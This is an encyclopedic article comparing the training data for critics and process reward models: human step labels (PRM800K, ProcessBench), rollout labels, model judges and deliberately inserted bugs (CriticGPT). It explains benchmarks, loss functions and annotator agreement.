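# Critics and process reward models trained on synthetic errors compared with those trained on human labels

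## What critics and process reward models are, and where their labels come from

Critics and process reward models are language models used to find mistakes in the work of other language models. A critic reads an answer, such as a program or a solution to a maths problem, and describes in words what is wrong with it. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. "Evaluator" is the general word for both.

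An evaluator learns from labelled examples, and the labels are hard to get. People can supply them by reading solutions step by step, but this takes time and, for difficult mathematics, scarce skills. Researchers have therefore tried several sources that need less human labour. They insert errors into correct work, so that nobody has to search for them, sample many continuations of a half-finished solution and count how many reach the right answer, or use another language model to judge the work. Most of the experiments that compare these sources date from 2023 to 2025 and concern mathematics and code, where correctness is easier to check than in most other work.

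### Why judge the steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) is an evaluator trained only on whether the final answer is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built one for GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems released with the paper. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a model, marked a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Nobody had to read the solutions to label them, but the team acknowledged that some were marked correct even though they reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

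Whether that matters depends on what the solutions are for. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argued that the errors to worry about are bad derivations that reach the right answer, because wrong answers are easy to filter out. At DeepMind, they used GSM8K to compare a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's contained at least one bad step, though the human raters disagreed enough that both figures are rough.

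The same paper compared the two kinds of reward model. An ORM's label marks whether the whole solution ends in the right answer, while a PRM's label, given after each step, marks whether the steps so far are correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that when a solution is wrong, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where it is.

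Maths problems come with answer keys, but much other work does not, and a person who has to judge a long program or a technical argument may be unable to do it well. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposed critics as one response. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, so a person with a critic may be able to check work they could not check alone. In the paper's critique task, a model is given a question and an answer and writes a criticism of the answer.

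PRMs and critics overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "generative" PRMs, which first write a critique of a step and then turn it into a score, often by comparing the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no".

### The training example and the loss

Write $p$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the steps of a solution. One training example for a PRM consists of the problem, the earlier steps, the current step and a label:

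$$(p,\; s_{1:t-1},\; s_t,\; y_t)$$

The label $y_t$ is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. The model reads everything up to and including $s_t$ and outputs a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over the steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t) \log (1 - r_t) \,\big]$$

With a yes-or-no label, only one of the two terms contributes to the loss. If a step is wrong, so that $y_t = 0$, a score of 0.9 adds $-\log 0.1$, about 2.3, to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and the penalty is just as steep when the label itself is wrong. A PRM that correctly gives a bad step a low score incurs a large loss if the step is mislabeled as correct.

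The formula also accepts fractions, which researchers call soft labels (yes-or-no labels are hard labels). If $y_t = 0.375$, the loss is lowest at $r_t = 0.375$, so the model learns to reproduce the fraction.

Labelling steps after the first error requires a convention, because a later step can follow logically from a false premise, and whether that makes it correct is debatable. Uesato and colleagues marked everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, which also kept their comparison with outcome labels cleaner, since the step labels then added only the position of the first error.

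A critic's training target is a text instead of $y_t$. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by next-word prediction on human-written critiques, and computed the loss only on the critique, not on the question or answer before it.

### Where the error comes from, and who labels it

Anyone who builds a training set for an evaluator makes two separate choices, and the phrase "synthetic data" tends to blur them.

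Training data for critics and process reward models differs in where the errors and the labels come from. Errors can be natural, meaning that a model made them while trying to answer correctly, or inserted, meaning that a person, a rule or a model put them into an answer on purpose. A person or a prompted language model can label each step, or the label can be estimated from sampled continuations, which is called a rollout label. Labels for inserted errors can also come from construction, using the record of where each error was inserted.

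Construction can label only inserted errors, while the other three sources can label both inserted and natural ones. Some studies use more than one kind of error or label. Saunders and colleagues tested their critics on naturally occurring flaws in summaries and on flaws that people had written to mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) evaluates a code critic both by how many inserted bugs it catches and by how contractors rate its critiques.

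This distinction helps diagnose why an evaluator performs badly. If an evaluator trained on inserted errors misses natural ones, a likely explanation is that the inserted errors looked different from the mistakes models really make, and the remedy would be more realistic insertion. If an evaluator trained on natural errors with rollout labels does badly, the labels are suspect because the errors were real, and the remedy would be cleaner labelling.

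### One wrong step under each kind of label

A shirt costs 40 dollars. The shop takes 25% off and adds 5 dollars for shipping. The buyer should pay 35 dollars: 10 off makes 30, plus 5. Now suppose a model writes this:

1. 25% of 40 is 8.
2. 40 minus 8 is 30.
3. 30 plus 5 is 35.

The first two lines are both false, and the slips cancel. An ORM's training set would contain this solution as a correct one.

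A person who reads it marks step 1 wrong, whatever happens further down. The label is $y_1 = 0$.

For a rollout label, a second model, the completer, receives the problem and step 1 and writes, say, eight continuations. Five use the 8 without further error, get 32 and finish at the wrong answer, 37. Three recover, either by noticing the slip or by making a compensating error as above. The soft label is the share that recover, 3/8 or 0.375. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also defines a hard label that counts a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. Under that rule, the false statement "25% of 40 is 8" goes into the training set as correct. If each continuation has a 37.5% chance of recovering, at least one of eight will recover about 98% of the time.

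Wang and colleagues defined what they were measuring as a step's potential to lead to the correct answer. That potential depends on the completer, the model that continues the solution from that step. A completer that habitually rechecks its arithmetic would reach the correct answer to the shirt problem more often, which would raise the label for step 1 even though the step would still be false. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this sensitivity to the sampling model as a main source of noise in rollout labels.

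A judge reads the problem and the solution and gives a verdict on each step. It may or may not catch the 8. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction could move a prompted judge's error-finding score by 3 to 4 points, and that some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution they were given. That would not help on the shirt problem, since a new solution also ends at 35 and seems to confirm the flawed one.

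An inserter works in the opposite direction. It starts from the correct solution (10, then 30, then 35) and changes the 10 to an 8 in the first two lines. The result matches the text with the natural error word for word, and it comes with the label "step 1 is wrong", so no one has to read the solution to label it. Other inserted errors may not match natural ones this closely, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do resemble them.

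### ProcessBench

Testing an evaluator also requires labels. For the main test of mathematical reasoning, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba's Qwen team collected 3,400 model-written solutions and asked experts to mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. All the errors are natural, meaning they were made by the models rather than inserted deliberately.

The problems come from the test sets of four existing collections, and twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Models break their text into paragraphs unevenly, so the team had one of the larger Qwen models divide every solution again into steps of comparable size. They then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination before they began. They still hesitated over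 the Olympiad problems, so the team eventually gave them the reference solutions.

Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three experts gave the same verdict. The team dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. The table shows how problem difficulty affected both the models and the annotators.

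| Subset | Solutions kept | Right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step | Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

On the hardest subset, then, more than half of the solutions with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step, as in the simple shirt problem.

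To score on a flawed solution, an evaluator must name the first wrong step exactly. Noticing that something is off but pointing at the next line earns nothing. On a correct solution it must report no error. This gives two accuracies for each subset, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on correct ones, and the ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

An evaluator that locates 30% of the errors and passes 90% of the correct solutions gets $2 \times 30 \times 90 / 120 = 45$. The ordinary average would have been 60. The harmonic mean stays near the weaker of the two figures, so an evaluator that approves everything scores 0, and so does one that objects to everything. Papers usually quote the average of the four subset scores. (Elsewhere in machine learning "F1" combines precision and recall, which is a different calculation.)

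A PRM that outputs a number for each step needs a cut-off below which the step counts as wrong. Papers choose this cut-off differently, which makes their published scores harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tuned it on the MATH subset, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) fixed it at 0.5.

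Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong, especially on Olympiad problems, and that the solutions they dropped may include particularly hard ones. The benchmark's solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier, and current systems may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the older test and is still common. A model writes N solutions to each problem, the evaluator picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of problems where that solution has the right final answer. The test is popular largely because it needs an answer key but no step labels.

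It also measures whether the evaluator helps a particular model get more answers right at a particular N, which is useful in practice. The choice of N matters. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's results improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

An evaluator that chooses among sampled solutions can have little room to improve on a majority vote. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks. The majority vote was right on 66.2% of problems, and at least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7%. An evaluator choosing among the eight could therefore improve on the vote by at most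 8.5 points, so small differences between evaluators deserve some suspicion.

Best-of-N cannot show whether an evaluator found the errors. If the evaluator picks the shirt solution above, that counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of right-answer solutions from the same Qwen model, and found wrong steps in 5.1% of them on GSM8K and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. On hard problems, an evaluator that properly rejects right-answer solutions with wrong steps can score lower than one that accepts them. Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these models behave partly like ORMs.

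The step scores must also be combined into one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate probabilities. Wang and colleagues took the lowest. Neither rule suits rollout labels well, because those labels estimate the chance of eventual success, and the last score already takes the whole solution into account. When Zhang and colleagues switched from the lowest score to the last one, a PRM with rollout labels went from performing worse than a PRM with human labels to performing better, so a ranking under one scoring rule is weak evidence about which labels are better.

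For these reasons, recent work tends to recommend both measures. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats picking right answers and finding wrong steps as different abilities and recommends a step-level score alongside any outcome accuracy. When the two measures conflict, ProcessBench F1 better indicates whether an evaluator can find natural errors.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

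Suppose one PRM is trained on human labels and another on rollout labels, and the first gets the higher F1. We can attribute the difference to the labels only if the two models started from the same base model and were trained on the same solutions and the same amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues said that the training sets for their large ORM and large PRM were not directly comparable. The ORM's set was about ten times as large, and the two sets did not overlap. So they ran a second, smaller experiment in which they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and attached three kinds of label to the same solutions, so that the models differed only in their labels. Human labels on that scale would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM in place of human annotators. The "human" labels in this experiment therefore came from a model trained on human labels.

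Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the label only when comparing rollout labels with judge labels. Both sets covered the same 860,000 samples, and the PRMs started from the same base model. Their human labels came from PRM800K, the public dataset collected by Lightman's team, which gave about 264,000 samples on different solutions and only on problems from MATH. The smaller size puts the human labels at a disadvantage. But Lightman's team had deliberately shown annotators wrong solutions that their best PRM had scored highly, and in their small-scale experiment this kind of selection was as effective as using about 2.6 times as much data. Some of the apparent advantage of human labels could therefore come from how the solutions were chosen.

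Inserting an error changes the solution, so a comparison of natural and inserted errors cannot use exactly the same solutions for both. The closest alternative is to use the same problems, the same generating model and the same proportion of flawed solutions, and to test both evaluators on natural errors.

"The same amount of data" can also mean either the same number of labels or the same spending on labels. Comparing equal numbers can show which kind of label improves a model more per label, but a developer with a budget would rather know which kind gives the better result for the same money. Because a human label usually costs far more than an automatic one, the better source can differ between the two comparisons.

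Evaluation should be independent of the training data and of the model that labeled it. Before training on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The evaluation is also circular if the model that supplied the judge labels, or a close relative of it, grades the final test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends using an unrelated judge, held-out human labels or an outcome that can be verified directly.

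## Human step labels and written critiques

The human labels in several of these comparisons come from PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023. Its labelers read model-written solutions to competition math problems one step at a time and marked each step as good, bad or neutral. Their instructions, their mistakes and the choice of solutions they saw all affect any evaluator trained on PRM800K.

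### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

All the solutions came from one model. Lightman and colleagues prompted the base version of GPT-4 to solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept the solutions with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions to make it write one step per line in a consistent format, not to improve its mathematics.

Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, but the paper's main text and the labelling instructions in its appendix define neutral differently. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for instance because it is subtly misleading or a poor idea that is still technically valid. In the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check but does not advance the solution, and anything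 worse is negative. Restating that the shirt costs 40 dollars would be neutral under the instructions. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the main text's definition but probably negative under the instructions.

The neutral label let the team decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad. The choice made little difference in their own best-of-N test, where the PRM picked a correct answer on 78.2% of problems when neutral counted as good and 77.4% when it counted as bad. It could matter more on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the exact first wrong step.

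At first, labelers compared several candidate next steps at each point, and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. This method was slow, the candidates often repeated each other, and solutions contained long runs of neutral steps. It produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. For the rest, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the labeler stopped at the first negative step. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method.

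This phase had ten rounds. In each round, the team showed labelers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, meaning the wrong solutions that their current best PRM scored highest. Each one contains at least one mistake that the PRM failed to penalize, so labeling it should improve the PRM more than labeling an obvious failure. After every round, the team retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

One of the paper's examples shows an error convincing enough that the finished PRM accepted it. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up the same. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable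 outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer. Even so, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because labelers marked every good step before the first bad one.

For quality control, the researchers marked some solutions themselves and noted which steps a labeler could reasonably call wrong. Before the second phase, every labeler had to work through 30 of these and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 quality-control problems into each round and removed labelers whose performance dropped too far. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality-control items and the steps that labelers could not complete, about 800,000 labels remain, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

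### What the selection gained

The 2.6-fold gain from this selection comes from the small-scale experiments, in which the large PRM labeled steps in place of humans. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The threshold was this low because the large PRM leaned towards approving steps.

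To test selection, they trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. They filled 80% of each new training set with the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest, and 20% with the highest-rated of the remaining solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong. The large PRM then labeled the selected solutions. They estimated the gain by comparing the slopes of the results with and without selection.

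That estimate is uncertain. The model trained on the largest selected set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because the set took up a fifth of the pool and lacked variety. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the team had done during the human collection, was unstable at small scale and brought no gain. The labels also came from a model. Solutions that fool a PRM may fool people too, in which case human labelers would make more mistakes on a selected set and the gain would be smaller.

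Small models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every dataset size than those trained on outcome labels for the same solutions. Outcome labels from the large PRM worked better than those from checking the final answer, probably because the large PRM rejected some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

### DeepMind's earlier labels

Uesato and colleagues (2022) used a much smaller set of human labels on GSM8K's grade-school problems. For each problem where the model's majority vote was wrong, they took three solutions. Annotators saw the reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that is incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. After cleaning, the training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

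There were too few step labels to train a PRM from scratch, so the team started from the weights of their ORM. They used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The PRM's choices had a wrong final answer 14.1% of the time, against 14.8% for the ORM's. Among choices with right answers, 3.5% of the PRM's and 4.4% of the ORM's contained a bad step. The 3.5% is an average over raters that falls to 0.5% if both raters must see the error and rises to 6.5% if one is enough, so the small gap between the two reward models means little.

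The ORM's scores also agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to GSM8K. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer on grade-school problems, so the two kinds of label seldom differ there. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near tie to scale. In their own experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

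### Critiques written by people

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a critic by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 8,000 written critiques. (Shepherd is a different model from Math-Shepherd, the PRM with rollout labels.) Most critiques came from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, where the team treated a post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to the comment as the critique. They used keywords and votes to filter out jokes and bad advice. For example, they kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if it had more net votes than the answer.

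The other 1,317 critiques came from reviewers at an annotation company. Each reviewer saw a question, a correct output and a candidate output, and described any errors in the candidate. The tasks included arithmetic, logic, common sense and summaries. Models had written many of the candidates, so most of the errors were natural. One reviewer annotated each example.

The team then asked people to compare Shepherd's critiques with those of three other models on 352 answers. Shepherd won 72.4% of the comparisons with Alpaca, 59.7% with SelFee and 49.6% with the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The comparison with SelFee is the most informative because SelFee has the same base model as Shepherd and learned from 178,000 examples produced by ChatGPT. Training on about 8,000 human critiques therefore worked better than training on a far larger machine-made set, but the sets differ in more than their source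 because SelFee's data also taught it to revise its own answers.

People can prefer a critic that is worse at finding errors. Shepherd earned the top rating, given for a correct verdict with very useful suggestions, more often than ChatGPT did, but it also gave a wrong verdict on the answer more often.

### Disagreement and wrong labels

Uesato and colleagues published unusually full figures on annotator agreement. They screened candidates on solutions where three researchers had identified the same first wrong step, and only 21 of 91 candidates got at least three out of four right. They later dropped four of the 21 for low agreement with the others, along with 21% of the data. On the training set, the remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, since the team had used the same solutions to decide whom to drop.

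Agreement was much weaker on solutions with right answers. Asked whether the whole solution was sound, two raters agreed 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The raters' observed agreement was $p_o = 0.87$, only a little above the agreement expected by chance, which $\kappa = 0.34$ puts at $p_e \approx 0.80$. Chance agreement is this high because nearly all of these solutions are sound, so two raters who approved almost everything without reading it would agree about 80% of the time. The raters struggled with the errors that a final-answer check misses.

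The PRM800K paper gives the 75% threshold for admitting labelers but no agreement rate between them. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts the dataset's accuracy at around 80%, but the only support for that figure is a GitHub discussion, so it is an informal estimate.

The ProcessBench experts disagreed more often than the published agreement rates suggest, because those rates cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The first three experts agreed on about two thirds of these. If the team dropped 30% of all solutions, the three agreed on a little under half of everything they read. They agreed more often when a solution was correct, on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions and 80.1% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. This is partly because experts who find a solution incorrect must also agree on which step contains the first error.

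Agreement among experts does not guarantee a correct label. In just under 1% of cases, mostly Olympiad problems, the experts agreed that a solution had no error although its final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues removed these cases. They could not use the final answer to catch missed errors in solutions that ended correctly, so any such errors would have stayed in the benchmark.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels and trained evaluators on the result. PRMs that output a score directly were highly sensitive to the noise, while generative PRMs, which write out their reasoning first, were robust to it in mathematics. Human labeling errors, however, probably cluster on hard steps rather than occurring at random, so an evaluator could learn them as a pattern.

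### One solver, one kind of problem

The mistakes in PRM800K all come from a single fine-tuned GPT-4 solving MATH problems in 2023. Lightman and colleagues also tested their PRM on newer questions from American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, but the same model generated the solutions. When the PRM chose among 100 solutions to each question, it was right on 72.9% of the questions, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote.

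*VersaPRM* tested a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K with a different solver and on subjects beyond mathematics. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each college-level multiple-choice question, and the PRM's scores weighted a vote among them. Compared with a plain majority vote, this added 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but only about 0.3 in law and philosophy. Human labels on mathematics seem to carry over to nearby subjects but not much further, so a team that wants an evaluator for law would have to pay for new human labels or find another source of labels.

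### Judgement calls

Some disagreements come from differing standards rather than skill. One of DeepMind's annotators marked a solution as wrong because it contained a blank line, but the researchers said they would have marked it correct. PRM800K's labelers had to decide whether a correct step was also "reasonable". Meta's reviewers had a separate category for redundancy, and Wang and colleagues deleted all the feedback in it because they did not find it helpful.

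Competent readers can disagree on whether a repeated line is a fault, so adding annotators would not settle such questions. The usual remedy is a narrower instruction, such as asking only for the first false step. This removes most disagreements about style, but an evaluator trained on those labels learns nothing about clarity or wasted effort.

### Independence from the completer

Even noisy human labels have one advantage over rollout labels. A person judges whether the step is true, so the label does not depend on the strength of the model that continues the solution (the completer). *Athena* (2025) compared rollout labels with human labels on 50 PRM800K problems. Depending on the completer, 78.2% or 83.4% of the rollout labels matched the human ones. On steps where a weak and a strong completer gave the same label, 94.1% matched.

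The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so some of the mismatches may be human mistakes. Human labels also depend on the annotators' ability and instructions, much as rollout labels depend on the completer. But if two annotators disagree about a step, a third can read it and decide who is right. Rollout labels from two completers can differ without either being wrong, because each label measures only that completer's chance of reaching the answer and doesn't show whether the step is true.

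Human labels have a larger advantage for proofs, because rollout labels require a final answer to check and most proofs do not end in one.

### Olympiad solutions, proofs and science

Several teams have since collected human labels on harder material, mainly to test evaluators. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Most of the problems have no short answer to check. Annotators, most with advanced graduate training, marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Each annotation went through three rounds of review, and the work took more than 500 hours.

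Their rules are stricter than those of the earlier datasets. A step that relies on a theorem earns no credit unless the solution states and applies the theorem properly, and every step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong. Under these rules, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. A Qwen PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 here on the same task of finding the first error. The problems, solvers and marking rules all differ from ProcessBench's, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

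For advanced proofs, the annotators in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) look for gaps as well as false statements. They treat plausible but unsupported claims conservatively and read past minor defects to the first fatal error. They see each proof alongside several models' assessments, which include guesses at the first wrong step. They are told not to trust these assessments by default, but they may still lean towards marking an error that a model suggested. Their labels would then be less independent of models than human labels are supposed to be.

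In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), people checked a model's verdicts on 600 items from six university subjects. They agreed with 85.9% of the verdicts overall, ranging from 83.5% in differential geometry to 88.1% in mathematical analysis. The model was more often too strict than too lenient. People accepted 18.1% of the items it had rejected and rejected 8.7% of those it had accepted. These figures compare people with a model, so they do not measure how often two mathematicians would disagree about the same proof.

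Outside mathematics, annotators are usually less specialized. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic. Its annotators held bachelor's degrees, and those who labeled science questions held them in the relevant subject. Three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the team accepted a label if at least two agreed. All three agreed on between 72% and 92% of the solutions kept, depending on the field, and the team discarded about 15% of solutions overall. These figures do not show whether the annotators were more reliable than ProcessBench's, even though the numbers look better, because ProcessBench required three matching verdicts.

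Qualified readers are harder to find for more specialized material. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists marked the first false step in model solutions to physics problems. They returned 204 complete annotations on 198 solutions, so at most six solutions got a second reading in the main study. After exclusions, 174 of the final 237 solutions had a physicist's label. The researchers themselves settled 42 of the 237 labels.

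## Code critics trained on bugs that people inserted

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code, mostly on inserted errors. Nat McAleese's team paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rank critiques of the altered code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (June 2024) reports the critic's performance on both inserted and natural bugs.

### Planted flaws in summaries

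Two years earlier at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues had used known flaws, but only to test their critics. The critics judged summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and were trained mostly on critiques of model-written summaries that had no deliberate flaws. In the main experiment, people listed every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults.

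That result is ambiguous, because people who see a list of plausible complaints may accept false ones. So labelers also wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and recorded what the flaw was. Readers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them (each ±5 points). The labelers who planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques valid when readers had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

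McAleese's team moved planted errors from the test into the training data. Instead of training the model to imitate human critiques, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rank highly.

### From working code to ranked critiques

The team took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline and kept the answers that were at least half Python. A contractor then inserted a subtle bug into each answer, a step the paper calls tampering. In one example, a function that builds *n* separate empty lists is changed to return the same list *n* times. The new version is shorter and looks correct, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

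After inserting a bug, contractors described it as if they had found it in code review. They also ran an existing critic on the changed code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught the bug too easily, they were supposed to try a trickier one. The team did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for the researchers and the critics to find. These contractors created mistakes to fool the critic, while PRM800K's collectors had looked for natural mistakes that fooled their current evaluator. The team updated the critic twice during collection, so many of the bugs had to fool an early CriticGPT.

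The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the tampered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was a "gold critique" made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it included nitpicks or reported bugs that didn't exist, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critique, though they sometimes admitted that a model's was better.

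A reward model learned from the overall rankings to predict how highly a person would rank a critique. CriticGPT was then trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The paper says the "large majority" of the training data came from tampering, but its token counts imply roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, a smaller majority than the phrase suggests.

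A search procedure improves the critiques further when CriticGPT is in use. It repeatedly forces the model to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, collects 28 candidate critiques this way, and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique quotes, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A larger $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also make more false claims.

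CriticGPT's training data combine inserted errors with human labels. The contractor knows where the bug is because they inserted it, but the reward model learns from human rankings of critiques. Those rankings also reflect judgments that can't be made from the record of the bug alone, such as whether a second complaint in the same critique is a nitpick. People still have to invent every bug and rank every set of critiques.

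### Why a known bug makes ranking easier

When a contractor compares two critiques of a program with no inserted bugs, one might be about a variable name and the other about a possible fault in a library the contractor has never used. To rank them, the contractor must work out whether the fault is real and whether both critiques missed something worse. A contractor who can do neither may well choose the critique that reads better. Many programs also contain no severe bug, and the critic learns little from comparisons on those programs.

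When the bug is known, much of grading a critique is checking whether it mentions that bug. This is easiest for the person who inserted the bug, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives that as the benefit of having the same person insert bugs and grade critiques.

The paper's agreement figures support the argument. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained nitpicks or invented a problem. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated code with no reference bug. They agreed significantly more when the code had been tampered with and came with a description of the bug. The two sets contained different programs, which may explain some of that difference.

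The written record of a bug is the useful part, and inserting the bug is only one way to get that record. A natural bug also has one if somebody has already found and described it, which complicates the paper's most relevant experiment.

### Training without the inserted bugs

McAleese's team also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. In this study, then, code with inserted bugs was the better training material even for finding natural bugs.

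The evidence for this is thin. The paper gives no scores for the comparison and says the result held at the team's compute budget. GPT-4 did the scoring, using the same questions that contractors answered elsewhere, and the team reported no human evaluation of these critics. The team suspected that contractors' low agreement on code without a reference bug had produced a worse reward model.

If they were right, the problem was the labels, not the natural errors. A critic trained on natural bugs that someone had already described might have matched or beaten CriticGPT, but the paper includes no such critic. Leaving out the tampered code may also have reduced the amount of data. It made up more than half of the answers by the counts above, and the paper doesn't mention replacing it.

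Production ChatGPT had far more data and training behind it than CriticGPT, so the team also ran a better-controlled comparison with a smaller ChatGPT-style model, trained on ordinary ChatGPT data with a similar setup. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure was more comprehensive than this model and less prone to nitpicks and false claims. The critique data therefore helped with natural bugs, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the inserted bugs and how much from practice at writing critiques.

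### How CriticGPT did on natural bugs

For the natural test, the team collected programming answers that an earlier rater had scored poorly and found a clear fault in. Contractors compared critiques of these answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| Critiques compared on natural bugs | First preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
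| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

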